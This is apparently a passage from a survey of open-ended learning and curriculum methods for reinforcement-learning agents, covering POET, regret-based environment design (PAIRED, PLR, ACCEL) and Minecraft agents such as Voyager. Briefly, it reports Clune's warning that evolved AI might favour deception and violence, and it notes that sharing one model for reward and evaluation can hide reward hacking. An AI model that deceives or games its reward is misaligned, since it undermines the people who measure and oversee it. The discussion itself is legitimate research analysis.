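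The objection does little to weaken the finding that direct training fails on these courses. All the attempts missed by around 190 points or more and failed in a consistent way, so the courses were beyond that method. But the result doesn't establish that POET would do better on a course someone else had chosen. The experiment without transfers avoids this problem, because both versions of POET invented their own courses, which were graded using the same thresholds. The evidence is therefore stronger for the importance of transfer than for POET's superiority to a curriculum.

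Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, tested walkers on courses that POET had not selected. Their version of POET evolved the size of the walker's legs as well as its network. They compared it with a handmade curriculum that rotated through five courses and made four of them harder as the walkers improved. POET produced more varied bodies and did better on flat ground, but the handmade curriculum did best on the hardest unseen courses. Each run used about 1,900 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 61,000 for a run of the original POET, and POET's courses had not become very difficult by the end. The handmade curriculum's advantage on hard courses may therefore not hold in a much longer run.

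### Courses drawn by evolving networks

Eight numbers can describe a great many courses, but only a few kinds of obstacle. Wang and colleagues expected POET to "max out" the obstacles' difficulty eventually. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a *compositional pattern-producing network*, a small neural network that draws the course by computing the height of the ground at each horizontal position. The first networks are very simple and draw flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add nodes and connections, and the landscapes become more intricate. Since the networks can keep growing, they can in theory draw a landscape of any shape.

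This change required a new measure of novelty, because a fixed list of numbers no longer described each course. The enhanced version ranks the walkers by their performance on each course and compares the rankings. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there, but the same gait may put it first on a course with high stumps. If a new course changes the ranking, it probably poses a different kind of challenge.

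To calculate the measure, POET scores all past and present walkers on a course and *clips* the scores, setting any score beyond an upper or lower bound to that bound. It then replaces the scores with ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. With five walkers, the ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each walker's two ranks. The distance is zero if both courses put the walkers in the same order, however different the courses look. If one course reverses the other's order, the five walkers' ranks differ by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the distance is about 1.58.

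On the old type of course, this measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-designed measure did, but it took about 82% more computation. It doesn't depend on facts about terrain, so researchers could also use it for mazes or maths problems.

Wang and colleagues also made the rule for transfers stricter. A visiting walker now had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the new course. The share of successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22%, but POET still reached the same variety and difficulty with about a fifth less computation. Many earlier transfers had probably succeeded through lucky scores.

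### Counting new courses

The 2020 work also introduced a way to measure whether progress was continuing, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS). A course adds one to the count if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and a walker eventually solves it.

Such a count would soon stop rising for the multiplication template, though a simple tally of new tasks would keep rising. Impossible courses would add nothing to the count.

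But ANNECS does not measure the ability of any single walker. Wang and colleagues tested each walker from the first 80 courses that one run created and solved on all 80 courses. None could handle most of them, and walkers had limited success even on courses older than their own. A new course can therefore add to the count because no existing specialist suits it. The count may keep rising as POET collects more specialists, even if no walker can do everything its predecessors could. That is a serious limitation for someone who wants one learner to keep improving. ACCEL, a later method that also builds levels through small edits, trains a single agent on all of them.

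Wang and colleagues repeated the earlier controls with a more systematic choice of targets. From each of five runs, they took one course solved early, one from the middle and one solved late, each time choosing the course on which walkers had the lowest initial score. They tried to solve these 15 courses with two training methods, using each both directly and through a curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat ground to its full height. Direct training solved none of the late courses, and the curriculum did significantly worse on them than POET. POET had already solved all the targets, but the fixed rule made it harder to pick the examples that most favored it.

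### Why one version reached a plateau

The central experiment compared how the ANNECS count grew in each version over 60,000 iterations. The two counts grew at a similar rate at first, but the original's then slowed and leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count was still rising at 60,000. Its growth was almost linear, though a little slower after 30,000. One such run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

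Wang and colleagues said the original POET plateaued because its task space had only a few types of obstacle in regular shapes, so it gradually ran out of courses that were both new and learnable. They said the enhanced version slowed because walkers needed more training on harder courses to reach the score of 200 at which a course can reproduce. They did not publish the data behind this second explanation, but their 2019 results are consistent with it. In those runs, the average number of iterations POET needed to solve a course nearly doubled with each level of difficulty, from 638 for challenging courses to 1,180 for very challenging ones and 2,178 for extremely challenging ones.

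This explanation for the original's plateau is plausible, but the experiments don't fully isolate the cause, because the enhanced version also had a new novelty measure and a new transfer rule. Wang and colleagues tested each of these changes separately on the old type of course. Each reached the same variety and difficulty as before, with a different amount of computation, which suggests that the new landscapes account for most of the difference. Confirming this would require running the old courses with both changes together for the full 60,000 iterations.

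Even so, Wang and colleagues expected the enhanced version to run out of new courses eventually. Its networks can draw any landscape, but the walker's body can cross only some of them, and in such a simple world every physically possible challenge will at some point be familiar. They attributed this limit to the obstacle courses and described the algorithm itself as arguably unbounded. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicts a plateau once POET's walkers can cross every possible terrain. Experiments in a bounded world can't confirm that the algorithm is unbounded, but they do show that a richer task space can postpone a plateau by at least 40,000 iterations.

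### Later runs

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues reran Enhanced POET in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), using 20 active courses instead of 40 to save computation. Growth in the ANNECS count slowed earlier this time, after about 13,000 iterations. They attributed this to the fixed size of the walker's network, which they thought could not cope with more complex courses. When they halved the units in each hidden layer, the system solved fewer than 80 courses in the whole run. They then let the networks grow during training, and the best version of this method kept adding courses at a steady rate.

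The comparison between the smaller and larger fixed networks is good evidence that the learner's capacity affects how long progress lasts. The success of the growing networks is harder to interpret, because they used a different training method and many more evaluations. The best version also generally had fewer nodes than the fixed networks it outperformed, so too few nodes can't be the whole reason for the slowdown. Having half as many courses to breed from may also have contributed. Nasir and colleagues ran each method only twice, because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 hours of processor time.

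*Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (Zhou and Vanschoren, 2022) applied Enhanced POET to a six-legged robot on three-dimensional terrain. In a test on 32 unseen terrains from a separate run, Enhanced POET solved 91% of the easy terrains, 79% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Two standard training algorithms did worse, but they had trained on easier terrain, so the comparison favours POET. The experiment shows that some skills carry over to unseen terrain of a similar kind. It did not measure how long the system could keep producing new challenges.

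*Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes LLM-POET, another descendant of POET, in which a language model, rather than random mutation, creates new environments for simulated soft robots.

### Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of POET's senior authors, saw it as a first step in a much larger programme. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasts two routes to general AI, roughly AI at least as capable as people. On the manual route, researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. An *AI-generating algorithm* would instead start with something simple and learn as much as possible automatically. It would need three "pillars": learning the design of the neural network, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which to learn. Clune considered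 the third the least studied and probably the hardest.

Clune based his case partly on the history of the field. In computer vision, for example, researchers first programmed systems by hand, then designed visual features and let a program learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 trained the whole system on data, with better results. He also argued that evolution proves a simple process can produce general intelligence. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and Clune accepted that his approach might need far more than was available in 2019. He hoped that researchers could identify what made evolution effective and leave out the rest.

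Clune thought the range of environments POET could generate was much too narrow. Its obstacle courses could never include a door, a swimming pool, a game of chess or a maths lesson. He wanted an encoding that could express any possible learning environment, which he called *Darwin Complete*, and suggested using neural networks to generate the environments. He admitted that such a large space might be impossible to search, and that it might be better to restrict it, for instance to worlds with realistic physics. He also suggested giving the generator internet access so that it could set tasks based on real images or textbook problems.

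A generator that can produce anything also needs a way to decide what is worth producing. Clune doubted that rewarding environments for making learners more intelligent would work. Even if people agreed on a measure of intelligence, it would not help at the start, just as you could not use an IQ test to identify which bacteria were on the way to becoming intelligent. He tentatively proposed two conditions instead. Learners with experience of earlier environments should master a new one faster than beginners do, and the new environment should still require them to learn something. The first condition would exclude arbitrary challenges, such as the memorised strings that satisfy PowerPlay's rule, because earlier skills would not help with them.

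Clune also warned that this route could be more dangerous than the manual one. Designers would have less control over the values of the resulting AI, and a world based on ruthless competition might favour deception and violence. Progress might also come suddenly once somebody combined the right ingredients with enough computing power.

He left open what reward the generator should maximise. In 2020, another group proposed *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's score.

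## Choosing levels by regret in unsupervised environment design, from 2020

POET kept its obstacle courses learnable by discarding any new course on which a walker scored below 50 or above 300. These hand-picked limits suit only that walker and its scoring. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed regret as a measure that would work in any simulator, and the best-known methods for generating game levels since then have tried to maximise regret.

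### A teacher, a student and a simulator with open settings

*Unsupervised environment design* begins with a simulator whose designer has left some settings open, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point in a maze. Giving every setting a value produces a *level*, which is one task. A *teacher* chooses the levels and a *student* trains on them by ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer specifies what may vary, but not which levels are worth training on. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. A designer can easily specify that objects may lie anywhere in the bin, but would find it very hard to list all the ways they might be piled up.

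Domain randomisation is the simplest teacher. In a maze simulator, it places blocks at random on the grid, which seldom produces corridors or dead ends. Another obvious teacher earns reward when the student fails, but the surest way to make the student fail is to wall off the goal, which doesn't reveal the student's weaknesses.

Suppose a student scores between 0 and 1 on a maze, with higher scores for reaching the goal faster. It scores 0.9 in an open room, which is the best possible score there. It scores 0 in a winding maze, where the best possible score is 0.7, and 0 in a maze with no route to the goal. A teacher rewarded for low student scores gets the same reward from the winding maze as from the impossible one. Once the student starts to learn the winding maze, the teacher gets more reward from the impossible one, where the student will always score 0.

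The *regret* of a student's policy π on a level θ is U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π), where U_θ is the expected score on that level and π*_θ is the best policy for it. In the example, regret is 0 in the open room, 0.7 in the winding maze and 0 in the impossible maze. A teacher that maximises regret therefore chooses the winding maze, and must choose a different level once the student has learned that one. If the student fails two mazes, the one with the shorter route has higher regret because its best possible score is higher. The teacher therefore tends to choose the easiest levels the student cannot yet solve.

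### What the minimax-regret result guarantees

Dennis and colleagues treat training as a game in which the teacher tries to raise regret and the student tries to lower it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. They proved that at equilibrium the student has a *minimax regret* policy, one that minimises the largest regret found anywhere in the task space:

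π ∈ argmin_π max_θ [U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)]

The minimax regret rule comes from decision theory. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices in which the probabilities are unknown. In tasks with a clear line between success and failure, a minimax regret policy will succeed on every solvable level if any single policy can. Neither domain randomisation nor a teacher that rewards failure guarantees this.

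The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the current levels determine what the student experiences, and the student's behaviour determines the next levels. Each therefore adapts to something that keeps changing. In practice, researchers run these methods for a fixed number of steps and hope to end up close to an equilibrium.

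The guarantee also covers only the levels that the open settings can describe. At equilibrium, by definition, the teacher cannot gain by changing its mix of levels. The result therefore describes a good end state and is not evidence that progress would continue indefinitely. A student that could solve every maze perfectly would have zero regret everywhere, and its teacher could not find a level that would improve it.

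### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second student

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows for a level that a program has just invented. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates it with a second student. The *protagonist* is the student that the experimenters want to train, and the *antagonist* is there for comparison. Each round has four steps:

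1. The teacher, a neural network, builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the student, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. Both students attempt the level several times.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the teacher and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

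If the level is impossible, both students score 0 and the teacher gets no reward. The teacher gets a reward only if it finds a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

In the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues tracked the length of the routes that the protagonist completed. The routes grew longer over training with PAIRED, but not with domain randomisation or a teacher that rewarded failure. They also did not grow longer in a version with populations of teachers and students, which was the closest the researchers could get to POET in a maze.

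The experimenters then tested the students on layouts that people had designed. PAIRED's students did best but still failed most of the time, completing a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Students whose teacher was rewarded when they failed managed 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels completed neither. In another experiment, the teacher pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the experimenters removed the limit on the teacher's strength, the teacher rewarded for failure held the robot's score at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's teacher kept the task possible.

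PAIRED has two weaknesses. The teacher places dozens of objects before it receives any reward, so it is hard to tell which placements were good. The antagonist is also an unreliable stand-in for a perfect player. Jiang found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Estimated regret was high on these tracks, although there was little to learn from them.

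### Prioritised Level Replay: random levels and a memory

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) uses no trained teacher. Its method, usually called PLR, takes levels from a random generator and keeps those that seem worth replaying. At each step it either draws a new level or replays an old one, and it updates the level's score after the student plays it.

The score depends on how badly the student predicted its own results. The student learns a *value function* V, which estimates the reward still to come from a given state. After each action, the training algorithm computes an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the student expected to earn 0.2 from some position but earned 0.9, the errors are large, and it probably has something to learn from that level.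 PLR replays levels with high scores more often. Since scores go out of date as the student changes, PLR also favours levels it has not visited for a long time, a factor that *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) calls staleness.

PLR raised average scores on unseen levels by 28% compared with random selection on the easier setting of Procgen, OpenAI's set of 16 games, and by 76% when combined with the previous best method. On the harder setting, Jiang and colleagues report gains of 35% for PLR alone and 83% for the combination.

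PLR originally trained the student on new random levels as well as replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) recommends using new levels only to measure their scores, and training only on levels chosen for replay. The student then learns from less data, but all of it comes from levels selected for regret, so the minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium applies to PLR too. This *robust* version, which still generates levels at random, did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks than methods without replay, including PAIRED, which trains a neural network to design levels.

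However, PLR can replay only what the random generator happens to produce, and fewer random levels are useful as the student improves.

### ACCEL: small edits to useful levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) deals with that problem by borrowing from evolution, as POET did. Its method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), sometimes draws a new level from the generator, estimates the student's regret on it without training the student, and stores the level if the regret is high enough. Otherwise it trains the student on a stored level, makes a few random changes to that level, and estimates regret on the edited copy, which it also stores if the regret is high enough. In a maze, an edit adds or removes blocks or moves the goal. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly, so levels similar to a useful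 one are likely to be useful too.

ACCEL started from empty rooms, and its mazes soon had more blocks and longer routes than any other method's. After about 350 million steps of training, the researchers tested students on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any they had trained on. ACCEL's students solved 53% of them, and robust PLR's solved 25%. Students trained with PAIRED or domain randomisation failed. The successful students had roughly learned to keep to the left-hand wall. This rule works in any maze whose walls are all connected, so it could carry over from small mazes to large ones.

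The researchers also tested the methods on POET's two-legged walker. When eight course settings could vary, ACCEL's walkers reached nearly 75% of the best possible score across five kinds of test course, almost three times PLR's score. Domain randomisation did badly, probably because most random courses were so hard that walkers learned only to stand still, as they did when trained directly on POET's courses.

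For a closer comparison with POET, the researchers trained on a smaller set of five settings and graded courses by POET's thresholds for gaps, stumps and roughness. The share of "extremely challenging" courses in ACCEL's store grew throughout training. POET had needed transfers between walkers to reach that category, but ACCEL reached it without them because its single student carries what it learns on one course to the next. ACCEL also used less than 0.5% of the simulated experience that POET did.

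But the student had not necessarily mastered the hard courses in the store. On freshly generated courses that passed all three thresholds, ACCEL's walkers succeeded 12% of the time, against 1% for PLR. They seldom succeeded on six courses that POET had solved, although in nine of ten runs they completed at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. A generalist would be expected to succeed less often than POET's specialists.

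### The 2024 audit

PLR and ACCEL both rely on a substitute for regret, and for several years most researchers assumed that these substitutes were accurate. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two most common ones. *Positive value loss* averages the student's prediction errors over the steps where it did better than predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, subtracts the score the student currently predicts for a level from the highest score it has achieved there.

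The test used JaxNav, a simulator they built in which a robot must cross a cluttered space using only distance readings from a laser scanner. They took a student trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never completed to those it always did. A good measure should be highest for levels in the middle of that range. MaxMC showed no relationship with learnability, p(1−p), and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss had a weak relationship with learnability, but it varied so much that it gave many mastered levels high priority. The student was therefore spending much of its training on levels it could already complete.

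The researchers suspect that poor predictions are the cause. A robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't judge well how an attempt will turn out. Suppose it completes a level every time, earning a reward of 1, but at a typical moment expects only 0.6. MaxMC gives that level a score of 0.4. If the robot completes another level half the time but expects 0.7 there, that level scores only 0.3, so PLR would replay the mastered level first.

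The leading methods did no better than domain randomisation when four robots had to navigate at once. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the whole range of levels.

The theory itself held up. For a single robot, the researchers could check which levels were solvable and score those levels by the true failure rate, which is close to exact regret. Students trained this way did very well, but they did poorly when the researchers left the unsolvable levels in, because those levels scored highest.

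Their remedy, *sampling for learnability*, is to measure p(1−p) directly. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to learn from, and 1−p is the room left for improvement. Learnability is 0 at a success rate of 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at a success rate of 0.5. At 0.95, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so an almost mastered level has about a fifth of the priority of one that the student completes half the time. The table compares these values with exact regret, assuming that success scores 1 and failure 0.

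| Level | Success rate | Exact regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Regret and learnability differ most on solvable levels that the student has never solved. Regret ranks these levels highest, while learnability gives them no priority because a student that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Learnability is also more practical in that it can be computed without knowing whether a level is solvable.

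With the usual settings, the method tries the student on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The student trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of selected levels and new random ones, and then the method makes a new selection. Rutherford and colleagues compared it with the other methods in four environments. As well as using hand-designed levels, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and retested each student on the ones where it did worst. Sampling for learnability gave the best results on these worst cases. In the standard maze environment, though, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed test levels.

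Those extra trials take computing time. The researchers matched total computing time with rival methods in some of the comparisons, but not in the one with four robots. Their method also needs tasks with a clear success or failure and a simulator without random events. It still draws levels from a random generator, so measuring them accurately won't help if useful levels are so rare that 5,000 draws contain none. The analysis of the regret formulas explains why a method with a good theoretical guarantee could do no better than chance selection, but it covers only one trained student in one environment, so the formulas may not fail everywhere.

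*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), instead looked for a better approximation to regret. They report that existing approximations miss challenging levels, a problem that worsens as environments grow. Their approximation outperformed the existing ones, and they paired it with a generator that gets more frequent feedback as it builds a level, which addresses the earlier difficulty with PAIRED. The combination's advantage was largest in the larger environments.

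### Regret that training cannot reduce

Choosing levels by regret can stall a student's learning even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is at the left end in one and the right end in the other. Finding it scores 1 and choosing the wrong end scores −1. The student can only guess, so its expected score is 0 and its regret in each maze is 1, however long it trains. If the simulator also offers ordinary mazes with a maximum score of 0.9, regret in those cannot exceed 0.9. The teacher will therefore choose the T-mazes every time, and the student will stop improving while there are still ordinary mazes it could learn.

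The student in this example has a minimax regret policy, because no policy could have a lower worst-case regret. This satisfies the guarantee, but the student may be nearly useless on everything except the T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a game in which the student pulls one of 64 levers. The correct lever is visible in some levels and hidden in others, where the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Robust PLR, given exact regret, trained the student almost entirely on levels where the correct lever was hidden. The student learned to guess and kept guessing when the correct lever was visible.

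Their solution, ReMiDi, runs the game in stages. After the first stage, it sets aside the levels the teacher has been choosing and any the student can't tell apart from them. The next stage covers the remaining levels without changing the student's behaviour in situations that earlier stages have settled. In the lever game, ReMiDi's student pulled the right lever whenever it could see the answer. The method requires knowing which observations could have come from which levels, which is often impractical.

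These experiments were deliberately extreme. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stalling has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because the usual measures of regret are so inaccurate. They expect stalling to matter more as the measures improve and environments become more complex.

Scoring levels by learnability does not necessarily avoid the trap. A student that guesses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so the mazes keep the maximum score of 0.25 forever. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a floor may appear under any scoring rule. Scoring levels by the student's recent improvement would reveal the problem, but it would require tracking progress over time and distinguishing a permanent limit from a temporary one.

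When some information is hidden from the student, a curriculum can also teach it the wrong odds. In one of Jiang's experiments, a student crosses several rooms and then chooses an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. A teacher that looks for high regret tends to make whichever fruit the student has been avoiding the correct one, so the proportions swing back and forth and the student never settles on the banana. Jiang corrected this by computing rewards as if the fruits had kept their true odds, while still letting the teacher choose the rooms.

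### Larger task spaces

Most of these results come from mazes and obstacle courses. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the same methods in a much wider task space, a two-dimensional physics simulator in which circles, polygons, joints and thrusters can form almost any machine. In every level, the green shape must touch the blue one without touching a red one, which may involve walking, driving a car, swinging a pole or playing pinball. A random generator supplied tens of millions of levels, most of them either trivial or impossible.

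In preliminary tests, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than domain randomisation, so Matthews and colleagues used sampling for learnability. They trained the student for 5 billion steps and tested it on 74 hand-designed levels. Scores rose over training for all three sizes of level. The student solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. On the large levels, it improved very slowly and sometimes got worse. Matthews and colleagues think one reason is that random levels with more parts are more likely to be impossible, which leaves fewer useful levels to train on.

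Broad training can give a student just enough successes to learn a task that is otherwise too hard. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car must first back away from its goal to gain speed for a jump. A student trained only on that level for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general student, which had never seen the level, reached it about 5% of the time and learned to do so reliably with a little extra training. However, this happened on only two of the 74 levels.

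The rule in Kinetix is fixed, as it was in the mazes. ATLAS, a system by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, varies the instructions as well as the layout. An instruction might be to go to a ball and then to a red square. Instructions and layouts that are generated separately seldom fit together, since an instruction may involve a red door when the building has none. Only 2.7% of the random combinations were solvable, and the student learned almost nothing from domain randomisation. PLR and ACCEL did far better, and late in training nearly all the combinations they had stored were solvable. One version of ACCEL started with a single room, one object and one-step instructions, and reached similar performance through edits alone.

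The researchers then changed the generator so that instructions mentioned only objects that were present, which raised the share of solvable tasks to 83.4%. PLR and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3% from the change, and domain randomisation caught up with them at a success rate of about 92%. In this experiment, most of the benefit of the curriculum came from filtering out impossible tasks, and a better generator could provide the same benefit.

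This may also explain why PLR worked so well here after doing so badly in JaxNav and Kinetix. Tasks that a student has never solved are easy to set aside, because even a crude estimate of regret is low when the best score so far is zero. It is harder to tell which of the remaining tasks the student has nearly mastered and which it can still learn from, and a curriculum needs to make that distinction to keep the student improving past the beginner's stage.

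### Do the gains continue?

None of these studies shows that ability keeps growing for as long as training continues. The most suggestive evidence is that some measures were still rising when the experiments ended, such as the share of extremely challenging courses in ACCEL's store after 50,000 training updates. But that share measures the difficulty of the levels, and the walkers could complete few courses that hard. Kinetix comes closer to showing continued growth in ability because it tracked success on levels designed by people. Its scores rose over 5 billion steps, though slowly and unevenly on the hardest levels, and the experiment did not test longer training.

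To answer the question, researchers would have to train the same student with several budgets, each much larger than the last, and measure it on held-out tasks each time. The studies described here were mostly designed to compare methods at one fixed budget, and for that purpose, continuing to train after the difference between methods was clear would waste computing time.

Jiang, who worked on PLR and ACCEL, expects students in all of these mazes, racetracks and obstacle courses to stop learning once they have mastered the limited set of challenges. To keep learning, they would need a generator that can keep inventing new kinds of task. Jiang suggested that large models trained on code, text or video might eventually do this, but warned that useful tasks become harder to find as the task space becomes more varied.

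## Minecraft agents that set their own goals, 2022 to 2026

Researchers wrote the simulators behind POET and the maze experiments, and so decided in advance what a task could contain. In Minecraft, a commercial video game with far more in it, players explore a world made of blocks, dig up materials, make tools, fight monsters and build things, including copies of the Taj Mahal. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *MineDojo* that agents stop improving once they master a narrow simulator, whereas evolution has continued for billions of years because the Earth offers such varied surroundings. Minecraft appealed to them because it generates new terrain for every game and sets no reward to maximise or story to follow.

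### A rich world and a supply of tasks

Minecraft supplies endless situations, but an experimenter has to add scoring rules to turn them into tasks. The easiest rule to write checks whether the player has a certain item. Items depend on one another. Wooden tools let a player mine stone, stone tools let them mine iron, and iron tools let them mine diamonds. The player can then collect obsidian, a rock used to build a portal to an underworld called the Nether. The last stage is the End, home of the Ender Dragon, whose defeat is the closest thing the game has to an ending. This *item tree* is finite, and endless terrain doesn't extend it, because an agent that can find iron under one hill can find it under the next.

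Building in Minecraft has no endpoint, since a player can always attempt a larger or stranger structure. However, a program can't easily score the result. It can count the floors of a house, but it will struggle to judge whether the house is good.

Fan and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks. For 1,581 of them, a short function checks the game state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. These tasks cover survival, gathering materials, making tools and combat. The researchers produced them from templates by varying the terrain, the starting items and the quantity required, so there are fewer separate skills than tasks. They concede that these tasks are narrower and less open-ended than the rest.

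The other 1,560 tasks are "creative" ones, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, and have no simple test of success. The researchers wrote 216 of them, extracted 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and generated the remaining 302 by giving GPT-3 a few examples and asking for more. This was an early case of a language model writing tasks for another agent.

To score creative tasks, MineDojo collected more than 730,000 narrated videos of people playing Minecraft, 33 years of footage in all, and trained a model called MineCLIP to judge how well a line of text matches a 16-frame clip. If the task is to shear a sheep, MineCLIP compares those words with footage of what the agent has just done, and the resulting score serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. MineDojo also collected wiki pages and Reddit discussions, but didn't use them in its experiments.

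The method solved most of the 12 tasks that Fan and colleagues tried, with uneven results. Agents hunted cows successfully in 83.5% of attempts, compared with 48.3% using a handwritten reward. For hunting sheep, the handwritten reward did far better, with a success rate of 41.9% compared with 8.1%. Agents succeeded at laying carpet, one of the creative tasks, 97.6% of the time, but successes on the creative tasks were estimated using MineCLIP, which also supplied the reward. Fan and colleagues found that its estimates agreed well with people's judgements on a subset of tasks, but using the same model for both reward and evaluation can miss reward hacking.

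MineDojo's set of tasks also did not change as an agent improved. The MineDojo simulator became the basis for an agent that chose its own tasks.

### How Voyager works

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), from Nvidia and several universities, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to choose an agent's next task in Minecraft. The prompt sets the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, without choosing anything too hard for the agent's current resources and skills. The prompt also lists the agent's possessions, health and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 replies with a single task. In a desert, for example, it might suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

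A second prompt asks GPT-4 to write a JavaScript program for the task using Mineflayer, a library of commands for controlling Minecraft characters. Voyager runs the program and returns any error messages to GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to make an "acacia axe", received an error saying that no such item exists, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe out of acacia planks. Another instance of GPT-4 then acts as a critic, judging from the agent's state whether the task is complete and, if not, suggesting what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to a different task but may retry the old one later.

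If the critic approves the program, Voyager stores it in a *skill library* with a short description. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 can use as examples or call from the new program. A program for making a stone shovel can become a step in a longer program.

Voyager never updates GPT-4's weights. It accumulates only stored programs and a record of past tasks, so it tests whether a language model can propose a good sequence of tasks, but not whether training on that sequence would make a model more capable. Other projects, such as OMNI and *Dreaming in Code*, have used language models to choose or write tasks for agents that do train on them.

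### What Voyager found, and how fast

Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, which are roughly rounds of writing and running code. That was 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison, which the researchers had adapted from text-based tasks. The best of these was AutoGPT, a program that splits a large goal into smaller ones. Each version had three runs, and the table gives the average number of iterations it needed to reach each level of tool.

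| Tool level | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run only) | not reached | not reached |

Voyager passed the first three levels within about 21 iterations. Only one of its three runs reached the fourth, after about 80 more. Voyager kept finding new items during that time. Wang and colleagues describe its discoveries as consistent across the run, whereas the version without a skill library tended to level off in the later stages. They stopped at 160 iterations, when Voyager still had many items left to find, since MineDojo's gathering tasks alone involve hundreds of materials and objects. The curve therefore can't show what would have happened as Voyager began to run out of new items.

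The item count also overstates ability. An iron shovel and an iron axe count as two discoveries, although an agent that can make one needs to learn almost nothing to make the other. An agent can therefore keep discovering items at a steady rate while learning new skills more slowly, and the widening gaps between tool levels suggest that this happened.

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager on held-out tasks by emptying its inventory, putting it in a new world and asking for four items: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, usually in about 20 iterations. Without its library of stored programs, it still succeeded in 11, but took longer. The library also helped AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four. The stored programs were therefore useful in a new world, though they mostly saved time.

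In this test, the version without a library made a diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts when asked for one, each within 50 iterations. When it chose its own goals, it made no diamond tools in three runs of 160 iterations each. The samples are tiny, but its choice of goals may have held it back more than any inability to make the tools.

### Replacing the curriculum with a random one

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of Voyager one at a time. Choosing tasks at random instead of with GPT-4 caused the largest drop they report, reducing the number of items by 93%, to about four. They explain that some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order. An agent told to make an iron chestplate when it has no iron will fail however well it writes code.

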